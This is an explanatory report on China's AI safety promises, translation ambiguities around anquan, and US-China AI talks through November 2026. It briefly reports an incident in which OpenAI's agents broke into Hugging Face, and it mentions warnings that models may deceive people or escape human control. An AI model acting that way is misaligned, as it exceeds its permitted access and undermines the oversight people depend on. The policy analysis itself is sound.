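# China's AI safety commitments: how seriously they are taken abroad and how the United States has responded

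## What China has promised on AI safety

China's AI safety commitments are the public promises that Chinese leaders, regulators and companies have made, in speeches and in law, to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a list that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California updated in October 2026, traces China's interest in international AI governance back to at least 2017, though every statement it quotes dates from 2023 or later. Over those years, Chinese models came close to matching the best American ones. Foreign governments now face the practical question of how much the promises are worth, above all the United States, which set up formal talks on AI with China in September 2026.

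Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Severe risks are the large-scale harms these models could cause, chiefly by helping someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or through loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Some Chinese institutions use much the same categories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that when the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, revised its safety tests in February 2026, it added a frontier safety category covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A safety commitment is any public promise by a government or company about how it will limit AI risks, whether or not the promise is legally binding.

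### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (the absence of accidental harm) and security (protection from hostile harm, including harm to the state), so anyone reading these promises in English depends on the translator's choice. Most translators pick whichever word seems to fit the context. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, uses both and writes "AI Safety/Security", for instance in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

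On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), the yearly gathering in Shanghai where China announces much of its AI diplomacy. He told the audience that China 始终坚持发展和安全并重, which literally means it "always insists on giving equal weight to development and anquan". The official English in the bilingual text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The English reads as a promise to make safety a high priority, whereas the Chinese promises to give safety and development equal weight. The Chinese is also vaguer, since anquan could here mean keeping a model under control, keeping hackers out or keeping political order, and Xi did not specify which.

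The official translators were inconsistent even within that speech. In one passage they translated anquan as "secure". In another they used "secure" for kekao (可靠, "reliable") and "safe" for anquan. Xi's question about how anquan can hold once algorithms take part in decisions can be correctly translated with either "security" or "safety". The official translators wrote "How to ensure security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), an AI translation edited and posted by the newsletter Sinocism, has "how is safety to be guaranteed?"

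Party policy uses the word just as broadly. In July 2024 the third plenum, China's most important political meeting that year, made oversight systems for AI safety a national priority. It placed the subject under national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed to the official study materials for the plenum's resolution, which Xi co-edited and which emphasize acting before harm occurs.

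Anquan also covers political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by the researcher Alex Colville, examines a March 2025 standard that lists 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a safety pledge three months earlier contributed to the government's new standards, and Colville inferred that "AI safety and security" probably has the same political meaning in the pledge. He was disagreeing with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, who saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Because anquan is such a broad term, each could be right about part of the pledge.

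Kekong (可控), "controllable", often appears alongside anquan and is nearly as broad in meaning. The guests in Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) discussed the two terms' long history in Chinese technology policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, noted that "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used the word in two senses in a single speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials, in April 2025. He called for "autonomously controllable" chips and basic software, which is a demand for self-reliance. He also wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable, according to the state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central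 Committee Politburo* (2025).

### Four kinds of commitment

The promises differ in whom they bind and how firmly. Leaders' speeches, most prominently Xi's address at WAIC on 17 July 2026, are not legally binding, but they set a direction, and officials and companies then work out what it requires of them.

Government frameworks list the risks that the authorities recognise and advise developers, service providers and users on how to address them, but there is no penalty for ignoring the advice. China's cybersecurity standards committee released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, and SESEC, a European standards office in China, reissued it in English as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework is neither a mandatory law nor a national standard, according to DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*.

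Companies must follow the binding rules that cover them, and regulators can punish those that don't. One such set of rules is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature revised in October 2025, adding a clause on AI. In *AI Safety in China #23*, Concordia AI interpreted the change as a sign of continued policy attention.

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary AI Safety Commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described these as the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken, but noted that they have no means of enforcement.

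Five organisations turn up repeatedly, as authors of these documents or as commentators on them:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator, and a company must file a model with it before launching the model legally in China.
- TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards and the author of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranks it as China's most influential AI standards body, and the CAC exerts influence through its yearly updates of the framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.
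- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It made its debut in Paris in February 2025, and its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the State Council adviser Xue Lan, whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as policy entrepreneurs.
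- Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research laboratory and a founding member of CnAISDA.
- Concordia AI is a research group under the chief executive Brian Tse, who founded it. It follows Chinese AI safety policy in an English newsletter, tests models for dangerous capabilities and hosts a safety forum at WAIC, so it takes part in the field on which it reports.

### Statements by leaders and diplomats

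On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, chaired by the United Kingdom. Two Chinese speakers addressed the Council, but only one represented China. The other, Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was an invited expert, as was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng said he was giving his "personal view". In the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he warns that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". He argued that nobody has found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and that nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, a problem he thought might take decades to solve. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI. Zeng had signed an open letter that March calling for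 a pause in giant AI experiments, and he later joined the leadership of CnAISDA. MIRI quotes him alongside ministers, but he had no authority to commit the government.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, spoke for the government when he set out five principles for AI to the Security Council. His strongest language came under the principle on safety, where he said that the world should "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and that humankind should be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". These quotations are from the UN's translation of his Chinese speech. China's own English text, held in a Georgetown University archive as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), has "stop button" instead, and MIRI quotes that version. The meaning differs slightly, because a pause implies that the work will start again.

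Zhang called on the international community to build systems for warning and response, and on leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences, but he assigned no duties to China alone. He described work China already had in progress on laws, ethical norms and safety evaluation. He offered more exchanges with other countries and told the Council that China would "continue to prioritize development". He also wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own national conditions, and he complained of attempts to obstruct other countries' technology. The UN record attributes these attempts to "certain developed countries", and the Chinese text to "a certain developed country".

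In October 2023 the foreign ministry issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. The next month China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Unlike most Chinese statements on AI, this one ruled out something specific.

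Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He is also one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the party commission for science and technology. He made the remarks after his prepared address, in answer to Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder (China Daily, 2025). In the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding compares AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not dare to accelerate without trusting the brakes. He warned that disorderly competition between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore. He wanted the UN to take the central role in making rules, and cited its record on nuclear safety and biosecurity.

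Ding came closest to promising restraint when he said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition". Concordia AI translates the adjective as "reckless" and Geopolitechs as "unrestrained". The official summary warns of disorderly competition as something that might happen, while in the words that MIRI took from a video of the session, Ding speaks of allowing "this reckless competition among countries to continue", as though it had already begun. He did not name anything in either version that China would stop building or build more slowly, and he told the forum that China already had robust regulatory systems. Concordia AI still thought the wording significant. No senior official had previously applied "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to the international race in AI, and concrete government action had tended to accompany officials' use of "gray rhino" in finance.

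Unlike Zhang's and Ding's remarks, Xi's speech to the Politburo on 25 April 2025 gave instructions on AI safety to officials with the power to carry them out. Most of Xinhua's summary concerns chips, research, data and applications, but one paragraph covers AI's dangers. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and told officials to speed up laws and ethical criteria and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the Chinese government had never before used that phrase about AI, and the list of systems was among the most specific treatments of safety in any high-level document. The published summary gives no deadline for these measures.

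Three months later, Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, called at WAIC for a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, Geopolitechs reported.

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time in 2026. The guests on 17 July included heads of state and government and the heads of international organisations, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Outsiders had known Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI only from summaries of closed Politburo sessions, but they could read this speech in full. The second of his four observations on what all countries should do dealt with risk. He repeated his list from April 2025, calling on countries to build laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response,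 and said they should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Chinese media took up that line at once, and the news portal of the Chongqing city government and party committee made it the headline of its video report, 华龙网's *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026).

The Chinese and English versions are equally firm about human control, but the official English is firmer about the means. It says countries "should put in place" the laws and warning systems, whereas the Chinese verb, 推动构建, means only to promote building them. Both versions set a norm for every country, and Xi made no separate commitment for China. Immediately afterwards, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported for the Associated Press as a rebuke to the United States over its curbs on sharing technology.

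Near the end, Xi returned to the danger and urged his listeners to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures, a link the English version drops. In January he had told the Politburo of a similar worry about future technologies in general. According to Arcesati in DigiChina, the July speech contains his first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular. She and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group both picked out another phrase, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati thought "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models rather than harm people do with them. Lu was struck by the phrase's placement, because leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only out of duty.

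Arcesati was cautious about reading too much into this. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, used human control in a broader sense that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. If Xi meant it that way, his best-known line covers much more than machines that people cannot switch off, and it may have less to do with the technical problem of making advanced models do what their developers intend.

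In the speech, Xi also made new promises. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, develop application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries adopt MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. On safety at home, Xi said China was "continuously improving" its laws, policies and ethical principles so that AI would advance both quickly and stably. He set no limit on any class of model and gave no date for a new law. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China still expected tighter regulation, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

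## How US administrations have responded since 2023

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments made three substantive written agreements about AI. In 2024 they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The only source for a fourth agreement, that humans must take part in major military decisions, is Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

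The United States and China have seldom wanted to discuss AI at the same time. President Joe Biden's officials pressed for talks about the dangers of advanced AI, but by American accounts the Chinese delegation showed little interest in the subject. In 2025 Xi brought up AI with President Donald Trump, whose government kept quiet about it in public. By May 2026 both leaders wanted a dialogue, though Washington left the formal announcement to Beijing.

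### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

According to The White House (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, that government experts from both countries needed to meet about the risks of advanced AI systems. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden sent officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese team came from six bodies, including the foreign ministry, the ministries for science and industry, and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

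Afterwards the White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, Ward and Grant reported for Reuters in *US, China hold AI risk, safety talks, White House says*. According to the news feature *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in an interview for the feature that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

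That account of the closed meeting comes from the American side, but it fits the complaint about obstructed technology that China's ambassador had made at the UN Security Council ten months earlier.

The Geneva talks achieved little, and the group never met again. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, called the outcomes modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) said the meeting had stalled and advised both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

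Biden and Xi got further in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the decision to use the weapons because it also includes the systems that detect an attack and pass on orders. The accord probably succeeded where Geneva had failed because neither country had to give up anything it was known to want, and because it did not affect chips.

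Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could cooperate on AI. During the transition, he told Trump's incoming team that they should continue the dialogue.

### Trump's first year

The Trump administration did not take up AI talks with China for twenty months. Trump saw AI mainly as a race and has said that beating China matters most (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). His officials also opposed international rules. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

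At the same session, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to cooperate against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, according to Concordia AI. Washington did not take up either proposal at the time. In 2026, Bessent presented action on both subjects as an American aim.

Trump and Xi held the first meeting of Trump's second term in South Korea at the end of October 2025, around the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. He did not elaborate, and the American side never acknowledged that AI had come up. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) opens with Chinese commitments: to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, drop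 export controls on rare earths, end retaliation against American chipmakers and open China's market.

Concordia AI suggested that Xi's remark might show an interest in reviving the talks last held in Geneva, though it was too brief to count as an offer. Xi also told the other APEC leaders that AI would be on the agenda when China hosted them in Shenzhen in 2026.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

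At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for China and the United States to revive their government dialogue on AI. At the Munich Security Conference in February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Just before Trump arrived in Beijing in May, People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper, named AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries share. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, collected these statements and concluded that China's policy community seemed open to dialogue on the risks of advanced AI. It also warned that the views experts published around the visit were not official policy.

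Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. Bessent was the first to say publicly that talks between the governments would follow. He said they would aim to keep advanced models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. This aim suited both governments because they both opposed such groups and it did not limit what either government could build. It suited Chinese AI companies less, since many of them publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them.

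Beijing formally announced the dialogue on 19 May, when a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the subject. In the official English of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the two leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". Malay Mail (2026) translated the remark as an agreement to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue" and noted that Guo was confirming what Bessent had already said. Guo added that the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Neither account of his answer gives a date, a list of topics or the name of anyone who would lead the talks.

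Washington put less in writing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that, after Guo spoke, the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

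The official statements and the major news reports describe an agreement by the two countries to talk. They do not support later claims by some news aggregators that the two signed an AI "safety pact" or "framework" in May or June 2026.

In July, several sources told Reuters that the talks would be in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Four of them said Bessent would lead the US side. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, did not expect the first meeting to solve any major problem. He told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

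### New York, 20 September

The talks took place on a Sunday in New York as part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, mentions AI only in its headline and its closing sentence, which states that the teams also "held dialogues on AI-related issues". It names no AI regulator or technical expert on either side.

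Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the New York talks were the first under Trump. They were led by the officials who negotiate tariffs, rather than the diplomats and technology ministries that had handled AI in 2024. The trade officials have more authority to strike a deal than the Geneva delegations had, but they can also exchange concessions on AI safety for concessions on soybeans or chips.

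Bessent gave far more detail about the meeting than the Chinese side did. In an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC, which Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* summarised in Chinese, he said that Bessent and He had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline for AI incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that run out of control and non-state actors, including those who operate in cyberspace.

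Runaway agents, a danger that Chinese officials had reportedly dismissed in Geneva, were new on Bessent's list. By September 2026 each government had reasons to take this danger more seriously. Xi had warned of loss of control in his July speech in Shanghai, and over the summer OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for that attack. He told CNBC that the laboratories were responsible for what they built and could slow down whenever they liked.

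Bessent said that the United States had proposed the hotline, a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Fortune, 2026). China accepted the proposal within the week.

### The Washington summit

Trump, however, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before his formal talks with Xi, he posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He presumably meant that Department of Justice prosecutors and existing law were protection enough.

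A few hours later, Xi said beside Trump at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries, in contrast to Trump's resistance. Roytburg thought the contrast let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Yet Trump's claim about China's position had some basis, because Xi did not propose a limit on any kind of model in his public remarks, and China's official list of summit results does not contain one.

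Trump may have been warmer in private. According to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), a Xinhua account in People's Daily, he stressed the importance of maintaining dialogue on AI and said the technology bears on the future of humanity. Xi told him that the two countries had even more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". That phrase was probably aimed at export controls, since looser chip rules were one of Xi's main requests that week.

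Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the list's three sentences on the dialogue and the channel in full. China's list followed on 26 September in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh of eight items.

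| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
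| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

The sentences on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that the two sides must have drafted them together, which makes these the firmest commitments on record since the 2024 nuclear statement. They are still modest, because the governments promised only to exchange views and build a channel, and neither list specifies what either country would do differently at home.

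The difference over "super intelligence" is less important than it looks. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far more capable than any human, as Zeng Yi did at the Security Council in 2023. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and he has said that all US documents will adopt his term. A Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and its name does not commit either country to discussing superhuman machines.

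The White House's claim that Xi agreed to the new term is harder to accept. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both attributed the claim to the White House, and China's own list, published a day later, still uses "AI". Perhaps Xi politely did not object when Trump used the term.

The timing also differs slightly, since an October meeting would have satisfied the American "by November" but not the Chinese "in November." Both lists refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently counted New York as the first.

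China's list ends with an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The text does not connect this to the separate item on AI. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthrough in the summit and called the Chinese statement "light on details". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the new stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

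Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Beijing nonetheless continued its praise, and on 28 September called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

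### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent gave the fullest public account yet of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. Speaking in New York at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Reuters reported the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

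Discussing pre-release testing would demand more of the two governments than discussing how to keep models from terrorists. To compare tests, they would have to tell each other something about which dangers they look for and how, and perhaps about what their own companies' models can do. Bessent proposed only exchanging practices, not setting a common standard or requiring models to pass a test before release. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

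The incident channel was evidently not yet running, since he referred to it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), likewise described it as something the Americans hoped to build with China.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to Phoenix TV's summary, he called for cooperation to be the main theme of relations and for the two countries to work together more on trade, technology and cultural exchange, but he did not respond to Bessent's proposals on AI. The state newspaper China Daily responded to them two days later. Its editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help to control risks", 2026) agreed that the two countries should talk more and guard against misuse. It also accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting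 cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Chinese officials had raised the same objection in Geneva, but there it changed the subject, while the editorial combined it with support for the talks.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

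Trump and Xi met for an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit, their third meeting of the year, and their public opening remarks were friendly. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Trump talked about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the trade balance and American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told her that it was fairly easy to show results on farm trade, unlike on AI and chip controls.

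China's readout (a government's own published summary of a meeting), Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence from Xi on AI. He says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua used the American term when reporting Trump's words but kept "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. The readout says the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it does not mention the AI Dialogue or the incident channel.

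Bessent announced something much more specific the next day. On his return from Shenzhen he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the use of AI in war, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. Reuters quoted him at length in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
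- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These three promises differ in scope. The first covers every military decision, and read literally it would apply to an air-defence system that picks its own targets in a few seconds. The second covers only major actions. The third covers only the start of a major operation, so AI could run much of what followed. All three would require only that a human be "involved", which might mean no more than approving what a machine recommends. An agreed text would normally settle such points, but Bessent did not quote from one.

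Xinhua's readout does not mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions in connection with AI. Xi's sentence about human control could be taken to include them, but he had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September, and nobody reported a military agreement on either occasion. The phrase is standard in Chinese speeches on AI, so it does not confirm what Bessent said.

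The principle's absence from the Chinese readout does not refute Bessent's claim, because readouts are selective and Xi may have agreed to a general principle that his officials then left out. The principle would also fit China's earlier positions. China accepted human control over nuclear decisions in 2024, and Ma warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons in 2025. However, each government has credited the other's leader with statements that the other government did not publish. The White House said Xi accepted the term "super intelligence", and Xinhua said Trump stressed the importance of dialogue on AI. Until Beijing repeats Bessent's claim, it is likewise best treated as an American report of a conversation, which is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the September texts or the nuclear statement.

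Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using for cyberattacks. He evidently saw no conflict between the two. Since May, his public aims for the dialogue had steadily expanded from non-state actors to include runaway agents, then testing and finally war. China's published texts still went no further than an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

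### The November session and the G20

It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue held the session both governments had promised for November. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen, and on 10 November he said the leaders' meeting there would "advance" the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI, but neither Xinhua's readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

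On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for November, in a photo caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next. Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the subject Bessent had raised in New York.

China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had agreed to create in the same round of summits, had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. A full session on AI would probably have prompted a similar announcement. One or both governments may instead regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. When the September texts came out, the South Korean news agency Yonhap guessed that "by November" referred to the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen.

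Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit of large economies at Trump's golf club in Miami. Reuters named two trade items for that meeting: final approval of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of a tariff truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Neither government announced an AI item for Miami in its accounts of Shenzhen. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

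## Three readings of China's motives

Specialists in Chinese AI policy disagree about why China makes these promises. Some think its leaders are worried about severe risks and mean what they say. Others think talk of safety mainly helps the Communist Party keep political control, gain standing abroad or win concessions from Washington. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment tend towards a view in between, that some of China's leading scientists are genuinely alarmed but the government is much less so.

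American arguments about AI often rest on a guess about which of these readings is right. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he keeps hearing: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. People in the AI industry have told him that they are not experts on China and then defended a strategy that assumes China won't slow down.

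### The case that China is serious

In the TIME article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI (2025) rebutted a similar argument, that America needn't care about AI safety because China doesn't. He called this reasoning wrong, and also dangerous because it excuses a reckless race. He took Ding Xuexiang's remark at Davos about cars and brakes as a sign that Chinese leaders think they need safety to develop AI quickly. That would give them a selfish reason to be careful, even without goodwill.

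Tse supported this mostly by citing China's domestic measures. The National Emergency Response Plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments before companies launch generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market. China had also issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

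The Chinese government's actions at home are better evidence of its motives than its speeches abroad, but most of these examples don't show which dangers concern it. A regulator can remove a product because of its political content or because its maker never registered it. The emergency plan is stronger evidence of concern about serious harm, since Chinese officials wrote it for other Chinese officials and it groups AI with large-scale disasters.

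In its list of promising signals, MIRI argues more narrowly that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on global governance. It supports this with quotations and offers no theory of motive. Of the twelve entries in the July 2026 version, seven come from the government or from agreements it joined, and five from CnAISDA and from academics. The strongest language in the entries from the government concerns loss of control and risks "beyond human control". Only the academics talk about extinction or existential risk. Zeng Yi says that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and Andrew Yao warns that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The list is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants a part in making the rules and that some eminent Chinese scientists fear catastrophe, but weaker evidence that the government shares their fear.

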